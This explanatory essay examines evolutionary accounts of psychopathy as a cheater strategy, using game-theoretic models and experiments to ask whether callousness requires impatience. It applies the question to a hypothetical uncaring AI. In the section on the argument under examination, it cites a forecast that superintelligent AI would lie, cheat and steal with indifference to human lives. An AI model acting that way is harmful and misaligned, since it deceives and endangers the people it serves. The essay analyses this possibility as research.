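# Psychopathy as a fast life-history strategy, and whether an uncaring artificial agent would share its short-termism

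## What psychopathy is and what the evolutionary accounts try to explain

Psychopathy is a personality pattern that combines callous, manipulative traits with impulsive, antisocial ones. Callous people have little or no concern for the welfare of others and feel little guilt or remorse. The American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley described the pattern in its modern form in the 1940s. His psychopaths seemed charming and normal but had shallow emotions and no shame. He distinguished psychopathy from criminality, since many offenders are not psychopaths and some psychopaths never break the law.

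Clinicians have traditionally treated psychopathy as a disorder, but some evolutionary researchers regard it as a way of reproducing that succeeded among human ancestors. They try to explain why psychopathy persists even though selection tends to remove heritable traits that leave their carriers with fewer offspring. *Is it good to be bad?* (Ene, Wong and Salali, 2022) reports that heritability studies attribute 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in psychopathy to genetic factors. Researchers also try to explain why indifference to others should come with abandoned plans and avoidable prison terms, since someone who cares about nobody else still has his own future to look after. Several evolutionary accounts explain both by proposing that exploiting people and taking the early gain worked well together, so selection favoured those who did both.

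### Measuring the traits

Most research in prisons and forensic hospitals uses the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which the psychologist Robert Hare developed from Cleckley's description. A rater interviews the person, reads the case file and scores each of 20 items 0, 1 or 2, so totals run from 0 to 40. The usual threshold for calling someone a psychopath is 30, though some countries set it at 25. Some researchers use 25 to mark a high but "subclinical" level.

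Eighteen of the items fall into two groups. Factor 1 covers interpersonal and affective traits, such as superficial charm, grandiosity, lying, manipulation, shallow emotion, callousness and lack of remorse. Factor 2 covers lifestyle and antisocial traits, such as impulsivity, irresponsibility, a lack of realistic long-term goals, poor control of behaviour and juvenile delinquency. The two remaining items, promiscuous sexual behaviour and many short marriages, count towards the total but belong to neither factor.

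A high total score already partly reflects short-termism and brief relationships, so if an evolutionary test finds that high scorers act on impulse or have many partners, that result is partly circular. A more informative test is whether people who score high on Factor 1 alone are also shortsighted.

The checklist also reflects the prisons where Hare developed it. One item, on revoked parole, can apply only to people with a conviction. To study the general population, psychologists mostly use self-report questionnaires, including the Self-Report Psychopathy scale, the Psychopathic Personality Inventory and the Levenson Self-Report Psychopathy Scale. Another common instrument measures the "Dark Triad" of subclinical psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a cynical and manipulative style). Questionnaires don't require a case file, but they rely on people who may lie readily, or have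 little insight into themselves, to describe their own character.

Estimates of how common psychopathy is vary considerably with these choices. Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population*, pooled 15 studies covering 11,497 adults and estimated a prevalence of 4.5 per cent. Prevalence was 1.2 per cent in studies that used Hare's checklist or one of its versions and 5.4 per cent in studies that used other instruments. Rates in individual samples ranged from zero to 21 per cent. Part of the spread comes from who took part, since students and company staff had higher rates than community samples. After adjustment for sample type, the effect of the instrument fell just short of statistical significance. The rate was 7.9 per cent in men and 2.9 per cent in women. For prisoners, the review gives rates of 15 to 25 per cent in men and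 10 to 12 per cent in women.

All these percentages depend on a chosen cutoff, and the evidence suggests that there is no natural boundary at that point. Statisticians test for such a boundary with taxometric methods. If psychopaths formed a separate class, the individual traits would be only loosely related within that class and within everyone else, but they would rise and fall together in a group that mixed the two. The association between traits should therefore peak at the scores where the mixture is most even, whereas a continuum would produce no such peak.

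Guay, Ruscio and colleagues (2007), in *A Taxometric Analysis of the Latent Structure of Psychopathy*, applied several of these tests to checklist ratings of 4,865 male prisoners and compared the results with simulated data with and without a distinct class. Nineteen per cent of the men scored 30 or more, so any distinct class would have been large enough to detect. The ratings fitted a continuum, both for psychopathy as a whole and for each of its components. Four earlier studies had claimed to find a class. The best known studied 653 patients in a maximum-security institution and found a class only in the Factor 2 items. Guay and colleagues suspect an artefact, because the raters had worked from files alone, and files emphasise conspicuous antisocial acts. A later meta-analysis by Haslam, McGrath and colleagues, *Dimensions over categories*, supports their finding. Across 317 taxometric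 findings on many kinds of psychological differences, results favouring a continuum outnumbered those favouring a class by five to one, and results for the group of personality disorders that includes psychopathy clearly favoured a continuum.

"Psychopath" is therefore shorthand for someone towards the high end of a scale, and the threshold of 30 is a convention. People can also score high on one set of traits but not on another. *A Latent Profile Analysis of Violent Offenders Based on PCL-R Factor Scores* (Lehmann, Neumann and colleagues, 2019) sorted 215 violent offenders in Berlin by their profiles of scores. Its groups included prototypical psychopaths, a separate "callous-conning" group and a "sociopathic or dyssocial" group.

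### Four meanings of short-termism

Short-termism means choosing smaller, nearer gains over larger, later ones, whether through impulse or through steep discounting. Writing on psychopathy uses the idea more broadly. Gutiérrez and Valdesoiro (2023), in *The evolution of personality disorders*, list impulsivity, risk-taking and future discounting alongside callousness as psychopathic traits, and describe promiscuous, uncommitted mating as the psychopath's greatest reproductive advantage. In this broader sense, short-termism covers at least four different tendencies, and an argument about one does not automatically apply to the others.

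Acting without thinking means not considering consequences at all. A man who throws a punch during a quarrel does so without weighing his present satisfaction against a later prison sentence. Psychologists measure this tendency with questionnaires about planning and self-control, or with laboratory tasks that require holding back a response. In one task, numbers flash on a screen and participants should press a key only when a number repeats the one before it. The experimenter counts the wrong presses.

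Steep discounting of delayed rewards is compatible with careful thought. A person may deliberate for an hour and still take the smaller sum today. The standard questionnaire offers 27 choices between a smaller amount of money now and a larger amount after a delay of between one week and six months, and researchers fit the answers to the formula

V = A / (1 + kD)

where A is the reward, D the delay, V its value to the person now, and k the steepness of that person's discounting. With the delay in days and k at 0.07, a payment of 100 due in 30 days is worth about 32 today. With k at 0.01 it is worth about 77.

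Economists and engineers often use a different rule, which multiplies a payoff by a fixed discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, for each period of delay. A higher factor means more patience. At 0.99 a day, 100 in a month is worth about 74 today. Under the first rule, the person with a k of 0.07 takes 50 today over 100 in a month, but prefers the 100 if both payments are moved 60 days later. So he plans to wait for the larger payment, then changes his mind as the smaller one gets close. An agent with a fixed discount factor never changes its preference in this way, however impatient it is.

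Risk-taking is about odds and need not involve delay. Someone who puts his savings into a volatile fund for thirty years is both taking a risk and being patient. In one laboratory test, people see how many boxes are red and how many are blue, then bet points on which colour of box hides a token.

Another trait is a preference for brief relationships, with many partners and little commitment to any of them. "Short-term" here describes the length of the commitment, not how far ahead the person plans. Such relationships can take foresight, as when a swindler courts someone for months before disappearing with the money. The evolutionary benefit, if there is one, is a child, whose own children would arrive decades later.

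Measurements support the separation, at least for the first three. Questionnaires about impulsive character and laboratory tests of impulsive behaviour typically do not correlate, according to West, Psederska and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying distinct profiles of impulsivity for the four facets of psychopathy*. They gave 479 Bulgarian adults eight measures of impulsivity and a shorter interview version of Hare's checklist. The other seven measures jointly account for about 3 per cent of the variation in the discount rate, about 3 per cent in the quality of betting decisions, and about 1 per cent in wrong key presses, as can be calculated from the overlap statistics they publish. Knowing how rashly a person acts is therefore almost no help in predicting how steeply that person discounts money. The questionnaire scales overlap far more with one another, partly no doubt because the same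 person is answering similar questions.

Psychopathic traits were nevertheless related to several of these measures. Participants with steeper discounting scored slightly higher on all four parts of the checklist, with standardised coefficients between 0.11 and 0.15 when the other measures were held constant. Sensation seeking, a taste for novelty and excitement, was clearly linked only to the interpersonal traits. More than half of the participants were former drug users, who are not typical of the population, and none of the eight measures dealt with relationships.

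### Fitness, adaptation and mechanism

In biology, fitness means success in leaving descendants. Researchers usually measure it by the number of children a person has over a lifetime or, when they lack that number, by stand-ins such as survival or the number of mates. Through natural selection, heritable traits that lead to more offspring become more common in a population, and those that lead to fewer become rarer. Gutiérrez and Valdesoiro compare this process to a funnel, because many traits affect health, status or attractiveness, but selection acts on them only to the extent that they change the number or quality of offspring.

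An adaptation is a trait that spread because it raised reproductive success in past environments. A trait may raise the number of children today without having spread for that reason, and an old adaptation may no longer raise it, for instance because effective contraception has weakened the link between having many partners and having many children. An adaptation can also make its bearer, or everybody nearby, miserable. The biological term therefore differs from a psychiatrist's "well adapted", which means that a patient feels well and copes with work and family.

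Why a trait evolved is a separate question from how it works in the brain. People with marked psychopathic traits respond less to other people's fear and pain and recognise these emotions less well, and many studies, though not all, find unusual activity in and around the amygdala. These findings describe a mechanism, but brain scans can't show whether ancestors with such a mechanism left more descendants. As Ene and colleagues recount, researchers who agree about the neurological differences still dispute whether they amount to a dysfunction. Fertility records can show that a trait is associated with having more children, but not how the trait works in the brain.

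The distinction is especially important for traits that occur together. Callousness and short-termism might share a mechanism, so that whatever weakens concern for others also weakens concern for one's own future. Or they might have separate mechanisms that selection brought together because the combination increased reproductive success. Surveys of people could produce the same results in either case.

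### The argument under examination

Some writers on artificial intelligence expect that machines could lack concern for people altogether. Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, predicts in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* that artificial superintelligence would by default lie, cheat and steal whenever that served its ends, with callous indifference to who lives or dies. Such a forecast covers the callous half of psychopathy and leaves the shortsighted half open. Care, for an artificial agent, means a positive weight on the welfare of others in what the agent pursues for its own sake. One line of reasoning holds that an agent without care would still not share the psychopath's impatience:

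1. In humans, selection joined callousness to short-termism.
2. The join served human reproduction.
3. An engineered agent has no such history.
4. So the agent's lack of care would not bring shortsightedness with it.

Trait correlations bear on step 1, because selection could have joined the two tendencies only if they occur in the same people more often than chance would produce. Twin studies can also indicate whether the same genes influence both. Neither kind of evidence shows that selection was responsible, because a shared mechanism or a common cause in childhood could produce the same correlation.

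Counts of partners, children and surviving offspring bear on step 2. Mathematical models of how cheating can persist while it is rare, and of how a dangerous environment could favour early reproduction, also bear on it, but they can only show that a benefit was possible. Experiments on cooperation help answer a narrower question within step 2, which is whether exploiting others requires impatience or is only compatible with it. Evidence that psychopathy is a disorder weakens the case for step 2, and also for step 1 if the disorder damages several capacities at once.

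Step 3 depends on how people build and train artificial agents. These agents have no ancestors who reproduced by deceiving their partners, but some of them learn from text that humans wrote, and human evolutionary history can leave traces in that text.

Steps 1 to 3 are not enough to establish step 4. If concern for others and concern for one's own future depend on the same capacity, and an artificial agent would need that capacity too, then a lack of care could cause shortsightedness without any history of selection. Experiments on the brain and on decision-making bear on this possibility. The conclusion is only that a lack of care would not itself lead to shortsightedness. An agent might still be shortsighted for another reason, such as a low discount factor in its training. The conclusion could also be true even if step 1 or step 2 is wrong. If selection never joined the two traits, the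 human case would give less reason to expect them together in a machine.

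## How cheating can persist while it is rare

People can exploit cooperation by taking its benefits and returning nothing. If this cheater strategy succeeds, selection should make it more common, and if it fails, selection should remove it. Psychopathy seems to have neither spread nor disappeared, since researchers find it at low rates in several cultures. Frequency-dependent selection, in which the success of a trait depends on how common it is, could explain this. When nearly everyone is trustworthy, a cheater finds victims easily and few people are on their guard. As cheaters multiply, they meet one another more often and other people grow suspicious, so cheating becomes less successful. At some point cheaters and cooperators do equally well, and their proportions stop changing.

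Several researchers in the 1980s proposed that psychopaths are cheaters of this kind. MacMillan and Kofoed (1984) argued that sexual opportunism and manipulation drive both the male psychopath's behaviour and the evolution of the trait. Harpending and Sobus (1987), in *Sociopathy as an adaptation*, extended the idea to women. According to Mealey's *The Sociobiology of Sociopathy* (1995), they saw a female counterpart in Briquet's hysteria, an old psychiatric diagnosis that she summarises as promiscuity, fatalistic dependency and attention-seeking. On this view the same disposition looks different in the two sexes, so counting only male swindlers would miss the women who have it.

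### Mealey's two pathways

The American psychologist Linda Mealey, who used "sociopathy" for what most researchers now call "psychopathy", started from the social emotions. Guilt, shame, sympathy and love often make people act against their immediate interest, for instance by keeping a promise when they would gain more at the time by breaking it. Mealey borrowed an explanation from the economists Robert Frank and Jack Hirshleifer, who held that such feelings benefit the people who have them in the long run. People avoid a known cheat, so a person who stays honest out of guilt gets more offers of cooperation. The outward signs of these emotions are also hard to control, which lets other people judge who is reliable.

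Once people rely on those signs, however, anyone who can display them without having the feelings can exploit everybody else. Cooperators then get better at spotting fakes, who in turn get better at hiding. Mealey expected this arms race to leave a small proportion of cheaters in the population, and she thought people became cheaters in two ways.

Primary sociopaths inherit the strategy. They are at the extreme end of a predisposition that varies across the population, and they cannot feel the social emotions, although their intelligence is normal. Mealey expected every society to have a small and roughly constant share of them, drawn equally from all social classes. Secondary sociopaths have a weaker predisposition and turn to cheating when they have little chance of competing honestly. She lists poverty, inconsistent discipline, a disrupted family and poor social skills among the causes.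 Secondary sociopaths may well feel guilt, their conduct changes with age and circumstances, and their numbers rise and fall with social conditions.

If Mealey is right, antisocial people from comfortable homes should mostly be of the primary kind, and she cites some evidence for this. One study found signs of an under-aroused nervous system in upper-class boys who later became delinquent, but not in lower-class delinquents. In another, lower-class boys with biological risk factors were seven times as likely to have been arrested as lower-class boys without them. The ratio was 25 in the middle class and 28 in the upper class, because hardly any of the better-off boys without the risk factors had been arrested. These findings suggest that biology and hardship are partly separate routes to crime. But the findings would be the same if the biological risk were a defect that never helped anyone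 to reproduce.

### An equilibrium worked through

Mealey used the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, a player does best by cheating a cooperator, next best when both cooperate, worse when both cheat, and worst when he cooperates with a cheater. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Construction of Sociobiological Explanations* explains that in a single round, a player does better by cheating whatever the other player does. If people met at random and only once, cheaters would therefore do better than cooperators, and cooperators would die out. Repeated meetings change the result because reputation starts to matter, but the basic game cannot produce a stable minority of cheaters.

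*Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken, and mixed-strategy evolutionary equilibria* (1995), a commentary printed with Mealey's article, made this objection and recommended a version of Chicken instead. In Chicken, which biologists call Hawk-Dove, the worst outcome comes when both players cheat. The game is named after a contest in which two drivers race towards each other. A driver who holds his course beats one who swerves, but if neither swerves, they crash.

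Suppose that two people meet at random and receive these payoffs, which stand for reproductive success:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator receives | 3 | 1 |
| Cheater receives | T | 0 |

T is greater than 3, so exploiting a cooperator pays better than dealing honestly with him. Let p be the share of cheaters in the population. A cooperator meets another cooperator with probability 1 − p and a cheater with probability p, and so earns 3(1 − p) + p on average, or 3 − 2p. A cheater earns T(1 − p). The two do equally well when

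3 − 2p = T(1 − p)

which gives p = (T − 3)/(T − 2).

With T at 3.5, the share of cheaters settles at one third. If only 1 per cent of the population cheated, a cheater would earn about 3.47 and a cooperator 2.98, so cheating would spread. If half the population cheated, a cheater would earn 1.75 and a cooperator 2, so cheating would decline. With T at 3.03, the share settles at about 3 per cent.

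Colman and Wilson (1997), in *Antisocial personality disorder*, developed a model of this kind for larger groups. The disorder is a diagnosis that overlaps with psychopathy but depends mainly on persistent rule-breaking. In the model, a type of behaviour spreads when it earns more than the population average and declines when it earns less. The population settled at a fixed share of habitually antisocial people, and "with suitable payoffs" that share matched the known prevalence of the disorder. They also found that the share must be low if a cheater gains much less from exploiting a cooperator than the cooperator loses. The example with T at 3.03 meets this condition, because the cheater gains 0.03 over honest dealing and the victim loses 2.

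The match with the prevalence of psychopathy is weak evidence for the model, because the modeller chooses the payoffs. Raising T from 3.03 to 3.5, an increase of about 16 per cent, makes cheaters more than eleven times as common. Nobody knows how many extra children an ancestor gained by exploiting a neighbour, and the model needs that number to two decimal places. The prevalence is uncertain too. A T of 3.012 fits the pooled estimate of 1.2 per cent from Hare's checklist, and a T of 3.057 fits the 5.4 per cent from other instruments. The match would be much stronger evidence if someone measured the payoffs independently and then derived the prevalence from them.

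The calculation also doesn't show that anyone inherits the strategy. Colman and Wilson allow that the process may be social and only resemble natural selection, as when people copy whatever seems to work. They point out that locking up antisocial people would then only lead others to take their places. This could explain, without any psychopathic genes, why antisocial behaviour persists despite growing efforts to reduce it.

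### Two types, or everyone cheating sometimes

In the calculation, p is the chance that a partner cheats. A p of 3 per cent could mean that three people in a hundred always cheat, or that everyone cheats in 3 per cent of encounters, in which case the population would contain no psychopaths. Game theorists call the second pattern a mixed strategy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Evolutionary Game Theory* explains that a player with a mixed strategy gives each possible action a probability and lets a random device, such as a coin, decide.

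A population can also mix people who always cheat, people who never do, and people who cheat some of the time. At equilibrium, cheating and cooperating have the same average payoff, so a person who cheats one time in five does as well as one who never cheats. The payoffs therefore determine the average amount of cheating but not how it is spread among people.

Mealey knew that a stable mix can arise in several ways. Following the psychologist David Buss, she lists four:

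- People inherit different fixed strategies.
- Everyone follows the same random mix.
- Everyone cheats in some circumstances and cooperates in others.
- Everyone starts with the same potential, and childhood sets each person on one course for life.

She also suggests that people may inherit different sensitivities to childhood conditions, and she uses this to explain secondary sociopathy. Primary sociopathy requires inherited fixed strategies, so it is the part of her theory that needs a distinct type of person.

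Some animals do have such types, and Ene and colleagues give the bluegill sunfish as an example. Large "parental" males invest in growth and reproduction, while small "sneaker" males mate quickly and leave. Sneakers depend on parental males whose spawning they can interrupt, so the more sneakers there are, the fewer opportunities each one has. Biologists have documented cheater forms in insects as well as fish, but Ene and colleagues think there isn't enough evidence of equivalents in highly social species.

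Psychopathic traits in humans fit this pattern badly. A male sunfish is either a sneaker or a parental male, whereas people are psychopathic to varying degrees. Psychopathy also seems to depend on the environment and on many genes, each with a small effect. A parent with extreme traits and an average parent would therefore tend to have children somewhere in between, and two distinct types would blur within a few generations. If a single gene instead switched people from cooperation to cheating, a child would inherit the whole strategy or none of it, and selection could adjust the numbers of each type.

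Mealey accepted that many genes contribute and that the predisposition is continuous. She could still argue that, beyond some threshold, a small increase in predisposition produces a markedly different person. She already used thresholds to explain why fewer women than men are sociopaths. On that account, women need a heavier genetic load before the trait appears, which would explain why the relatives of female sociopaths are at greater risk than the relatives of male ones. But if crossing the threshold made someone a different kind of person, people's traits should fall into two distinct groups, and the taxometric tests showed no such separation.

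Mealey made the genetic problem harder in a later exchange with her critics, which Stoltenberg, Hernandez Cruz and colleagues (1997) published as *Commentary on Linda Mealey (1995), The sociobiology of sociopathy*. She expected non-additive genetic effects, which depend on particular combinations of genes, to be especially important in producing primary sociopaths, whom she was by then calling "psychopaths". As she had explained in a footnote to her own article, sexual reproduction breaks up such combinations in every generation, and selection works on the additive effects, which parents do pass on. The more psychopathy depends on unusual combinations, the harder it is for selection to hold it at a steady frequency.

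*Differentiating Antisocial Personality Disorder, Psychopathy, and Sociopathy* (2008) nevertheless describes psychopaths as a stable proportion of any population, and possibly a distinct type produced by frequency-dependent selection. A looser theory would not need a distinct type. When few people exploit others, being slightly more exploitative than average could be an advantage, and that advantage could shrink as the average rises. Hunt and Jaeggi propose that many individual differences that psychiatrists treat as disorders are explained by a combination of frequency dependence, specialised social roles, other forms of selection that preserve variation, and flexible development. This combination could also explain why people differ so widely in callousness. But the theory could no longer be matched to the prevalence of psychopathy, because there would be no distinct group to count.

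### The warrior hawk and other objections

Scott Stoltenberg, one of the critics in the 1997 exchange, attacked the evidence that sociopathy is inherited. The usual heritability estimates assume that genes and environments do not interact in any important way, but Mealey had cited nine studies in which they did. Stoltenberg concluded that the estimates were meaningless and that her model therefore had no basis. Mealey replied that she had based the model on the arguments about emotions and game theory, and that the estimates took up little more than one of the ten pages of evidence. She added that adoption studies, studies of twins reared apart and research on individual genes also indicated that sociopathy is inherited. Her reply works well for secondary sociopathy, which she explains by interactions between genes and environment. It is weaker for primary sociopathy, because only genetic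 evidence can show that people inherit a fixed cheater strategy, even if game theory shows that such a strategy would be stable.

The philosopher Joseph Cruz, in the same exchange, doubted that primary sociopaths could succeed with the psychology that Mealey gave them. She had described them as predicting other people's behaviour coldly, from experience of what people generally do. Cruz thought that someone who saw others purely as instruments would fail to foresee rage and revenge, which would make cheating dangerous. Mealey agreed that it was dangerous, writing that "many psychopaths are utter failures" and that the intelligent ones do better. This need not contradict the model, which requires only that cheaters have as many children as cooperators on average. A few very successful cheaters could make up for many failures, but the exchange includes no figures on numbers of children.

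Another commentary, published under Mealey's own title as *The sociobiology of sociopathy* (2004), objected that at least one alternative hypothesis explains her data equally well. It argued that researchers should formulate and test such alternatives before treating any theory as validated.

In an alternative theory, the "warrior hawk", psychopaths succeeded through aggression and fearlessness rather than deceit. The name refers to the Hawk-Dove game, in which hawks fight for what they want and doves back down. Hawk-Dove is the same game as Chicken, so the earlier calculation applies, with hawks in place of cheaters, doves in place of cooperators, and 0 as each hawk's payoff when two hawks have a damaging fight. With T at 3.03, about 3 per cent of the population are hawks. A correct prediction of prevalence would therefore support both theories equally.

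The cheater theory predicts people who seem harmless, while the hawk theory predicts people who benefit from being known as dangerous. Wilson (1995), in *Sociopathy within and between small groups*, suggested that conflict between groups may have offered sociopaths a large niche throughout human history, which fits the hawk theory better. Defenders of the cheater theory can point to studies cited by Ene and colleagues, in which people with more psychopathic traits were keener to deceive others and better at appearing genuine while doing so. A fighter has little need for that skill. But psychopaths also respond weakly to fear and threats, which suits them to fighting. Hare's checklist gives points both for charm and lying and for poor control of behaviour, so high scorers may include cheaters, hawks and people who are both.

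### Why cheaters must keep moving

In this calculation, strangers meet once and nobody remembers the encounter afterwards. Short-termism enters the theory only when reputation is added. Mealey argues that once a cheater is notorious, nobody who can choose will deal with him, so he loses the gains from both cooperation and exploitation. If T is 3.5 and his neighbours avoid him after his first betrayal, he gets only 3.5 from them, whereas a cooperator gets 6 from two meetings with another cooperator and 9 from three. To stay ahead, the cheater has to find new victims before they hear about him.

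Such a life consists of brief relationships, with little invested in any of them. Mealey therefore predicted that sociopaths would do better than average in experimental games with randomly assigned, changing partners, and worse than average in repeated games with a partner of their choice. But a person can live like this without being impatient. Someone who will never meet his victim again loses nothing by cheating him today, however much he values next year's income. A fraudster might spend years planning a series of frauds in different towns. The need to move on therefore explains only one of the four kinds of short-termism, the preference for brief relationships.

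The theory may not explain even brief relationships under the conditions in which humans evolved. Wilson objected that if sociopathy is an adaptation, it probably evolved in small groups, whose members could not move about as freely as a con man must. A cheater who couldn't leave would have been stuck with people who knew what he had done. The warrior hawk account avoids this problem, since a man who attacked outsiders could return to companions who had no complaint against him. But he would then have no reason to keep changing partners, so the theory would no longer explain brief relationships.

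Nothing in the equilibrium concerns impulsivity. Mealey describes sociopaths as impulsive and poor at waiting for rewards, but she explains this by their physiology. In her account, people with an under-aroused nervous system seek out excitement and respond weakly to the threat of punishment. Immediate consequences deter them more than later ones do. She believed the same physiology prevents primary sociopaths from learning guilt and empathy, so in her theory callousness and impulsivity occur together largely because they share a physical cause.

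This is in tension with Mealey's other description of the primary sociopath, as someone who weighs costs and benefits like a professional gambler. She partly reconciles the two by having him count only immediate outcomes. But this restriction doesn't help him cheat. A cheater who could wait for a larger prize and leave town the day before his victims found out would do better than one who grabbed the first thing he saw.

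## Whether exploiting others requires impatience

Someone who cheats a regular partner can gain more today but may lose that partner's cooperation afterwards. A travelling swindler avoids this trade-off by moving on to new victims. Game theorists study the trade-off by having the same two players repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma, where cheating is called "defecting".

Noll, Endrass and colleagues (2012), in *A Comparison of Professional Traders and Psychopaths*, set out the usual notation for the prisoner's dilemma. Each player receives the reward R if both cooperate and the punishment P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives the temptation T and the other player receives the sucker's payoff S. The payoffs must satisfy T > R > P > S. R must also exceed the average of T and S, because otherwise the players could do at least as well by taking turns to exploit each other.

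### How much patience cooperation needs

Suppose a purely selfish player meets a partner who never forgives. The partner cooperates until the player first defects, and from then on always defects. Let δ be the player's discount factor per round. If he always cooperates, he receives R in every round, which is worth

R + δR + δ²R + ... = R / (1 − δ)

If he defects at once, he receives T in the first round and P in every later one, which is worth

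T + δP / (1 − δ)

Cooperating is worth at least as much as defecting when

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

He gains T − R once by cheating and loses R − P in every round after that, so the more weight he gives to later rounds, the less attractive cheating becomes. Waiting to cheat doesn't change this, because he faces the same comparison in every round. With T at 5, R at 3 and P at 1, the threshold is 0.5.

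| Discount factor | Value of always cooperating | Value of defecting from the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 14 |

A selfish player counts only his own payoffs in this calculation. Being selfish doesn't change δ, which measures his patience. Lowering δ makes him cheat, but with a δ of 0.9 he will cooperate for as long as the partnership lasts, purely for his own benefit.

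A player who cares about his partner needs less patience to cooperate. Suppose S is 0 and he values each point his partner receives at a fifth of a point to himself. Mutual cooperation is then worth 3.6 to him and mutual defection 1.2, while cheating a cooperator is still worth 5. The threshold for δ falls to about 0.37, so with a δ of 0.4 he cooperates, whereas a purely selfish player would cheat. An observer therefore can't tell from an act of cheating alone whether the player had too little patience or too little concern for his partner.

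### When a patient player cheats

The threshold assumes that the partnership lasts, that the partner notices cheating, and that he retaliates. If any of these assumptions fails, even a patient player can gain by cheating.

Suppose the two players have only an even chance of meeting again after each round. A player with a δ of 0.95 must then weight the next round by half that, 0.475, which is below the threshold, so he should cheat. He is as patient as before, but he can expect little future gain from this partner.

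Detection matters just as much. If the partner notices each act of cheating only one time in ten, a player with a δ of 0.9 who cheats every round until the partner catches him can expect about 31 in total, compared with 30 from cooperating. If the partner retaliates only after two defections in a row, the player can alternate between defecting and cooperating without ever provoking retaliation, which is worth about 40.5 at the same δ.

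Some exploitation requires patience, as when a swindler spends months gaining a victim's trust. *Exaggerated Intergroup Bias in Economical Decision Making Games*, which discusses Mealey's theory, suggests that deceit may be most useful when open cheating is unlikely to bring an immediate gain.

### Psychopathic patients and bank traders

*Diminished cooperativeness of psychopaths in a prisoner's dilemma game yields higher rewards* (Mokros, Menner and colleagues, 2008) compared 24 psychopathic patients from German high-security hospitals with 24 men from the general population. As Noll and colleagues describe the design, each man played 40 rounds against a computer. In the game's story, a catastrophe had left the region short of water, and each day the player could collect only his own ration (cooperate) or take his neighbour's as well (defect). He got 8 litres if he alone defected (T), 5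 if both cooperated (R), 1 if both defected (P) and 0 if only the computer defected (S). The computer played tit-for-two-tats, which meant it defected only after the player had defected twice in a row and cooperated again as soon as he did.

Ten of the 24 patients defected at least once, compared with two of the other men. Mokros and colleagues report that the odds of ever defecting were 7.86 times as high among the patients. But the other 14 patients cooperated in all 40 rounds.

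Against this opponent, a patient and selfish player should have defected often. Constant cooperation earned 200 litres, while alternating between cooperation and defection, with an extra defection in the last round, earned 263. The patients averaged 204.88 litres, slightly more than the other men's 200.21, but took less than a tenth of the extra water available. They defected 4.38 times on average, which would have earned them about 13 extra litres if they had spaced their defections out. Some of them must therefore have defected in close succession and triggered retaliation. Impatience could explain this, but so could failing to work out the computer's rule.

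Noll and colleagues gave the same game to 28 professional bank traders. Twenty-two of them defected at least once, and the average was 12.29 defections. They ended up with 201.93 litres, slightly less than the patients, although they beat the computer by a much wider margin. The differences in total gain among all three groups fell just short of statistical significance.

The traders cheated most, but they scored lower than the psychopathic patients on psychopathic traits overall and on "carefree non-planfulness", a self-reported measure of indifference to planning. This suggests that exploiting others may not require impatience, but the traders knew the purpose of the study and the earlier results, received no incentive, and scored much higher on a scale for untruthful answers.

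Other early experiments had conflicting results on whether psychopaths cheat more. According to Noll and colleagues, Widom found in 1976 that psychopaths were as cooperative as other people. In *Neural Correlates of Social Cooperation and Non-Cooperation as a Function of Psychopathy*, Rilling, Glenn and colleagues (2007) had 30 people play repeated rounds of a game with the experimenters' confederates. People who scored high on psychopathy, particularly men, defected more often and were quicker to break off mutual cooperation. An impatient selfish player would do the same, but so would a patient one who expected his partner to forgive him.

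### Choosing whom to cheat

In *The psychopath's dilemma*, Curry, Chesters and Viding (2011) used single-round dilemmas and found that people with certain psychopathic traits cooperated less. The clearest link was with Machiavellian egocentricity, a readiness to use others for one's own ends. Impatience can't explain this result, because the players had no later rounds to consider.

Gervais, Kline and colleagues (2013), in *The strategy of psychopathy*, tested whether people with mild psychopathic traits cheat selectively, depending on what they can expect from a partner. Students who didn't know each other had a conversation and then played an unannounced single-round dilemma. Those with more callous and manipulative traits were less likely to cooperate with partners who had often interrupted them, or when the conversation had revealed no shared acquaintance, field of study or other common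 ground. Gervais and colleagues interpret this as selective cheating of people who are unlikely to become useful friends. They suggest that mild traits may be useful where there are "occasional opportunities for defection" (quoted in PsyPost, *Subclinical psychopathy is associated with strategic social behavior*, 2021).

This is how a patient but uncaring player would treat a partner with little future value. But students who defected on someone who kept interrupting them may have been retaliating for his rudeness. In *Why It Pays to Be a Bit of a Psychopath*, Lewis quotes a simpler explanation from Michael Ashton and Kibeom Lee, that deceitful and conceited people tend to take advantage of others when an opportunity arises.

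According to *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, people who used the same conversations to guess who would defect were generally inaccurate and disagreed with one another. Someone planning to cheat a new acquaintance therefore had little reason to fear that his manner would reveal his plan.

A stronger test is to have the same people play with partners they will meet again and partners they won't. Scheeff, Jusyte and Schönenberg (2018), in *Investigating social-contextual determinants of cooperation in incarcerated violent offenders*, did this with 52 violent offenders and 46 other men. In each encounter a player had ten units, and every unit given away was worth two to the recipient. He met some partners once and others twice. At the second meeting, the partner, who was really a computer program, gave back as many units as the player had given at the first.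 A player who gave up one unit at the first meeting therefore received two at the second, so a selfish player would do at least as well by giving as by keeping if his δ was at least 0.5.

Both groups followed this incentive. Averaged across the groups, players gave 4.04 units to partners they would meet once, 5.36 at the first of two meetings, and 3.57 at the second, when the partner could no longer reciprocate. The offenders gave less overall than the controls, 4.34 units against 5.11, but the prospect of a return raised giving by about as much in both groups. Among the offenders, psychopathic traits were weakly associated with giving less to one-time partners, but the association was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The offenders' self-reported callousness was barely higher than the controls', so the experiment is better evidence about violent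 men than about callous men.

Other experiments suggest that callous people are less flexible. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to divide some money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. A selfish proposer should therefore offer more than he would to somebody who had to accept. *Selective Fair Behavior as a Function of Psychopathic Traits* nevertheless reports that people with more callous, manipulative traits made lower offers to strangers in both situations, though the money was imaginary. *Mediating role of attenuated physiological arousal* reports that such people chose unfair options more often whether or not the partner could take revenge.

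Jones and Paulhus (2017) offer a way to reconcile these results. They regard callousness as common to psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism, and expected people with any of the three to cheat when the risk of punishment was low. They expected only people with psychopathic traits to keep cheating when the risk was high, because such people find it hard to resist an immediate reward. If that is correct, callousness alone leads to opportunistic cheating, but reckless cheating also requires impulsivity.

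### Cooperation and retaliation among students

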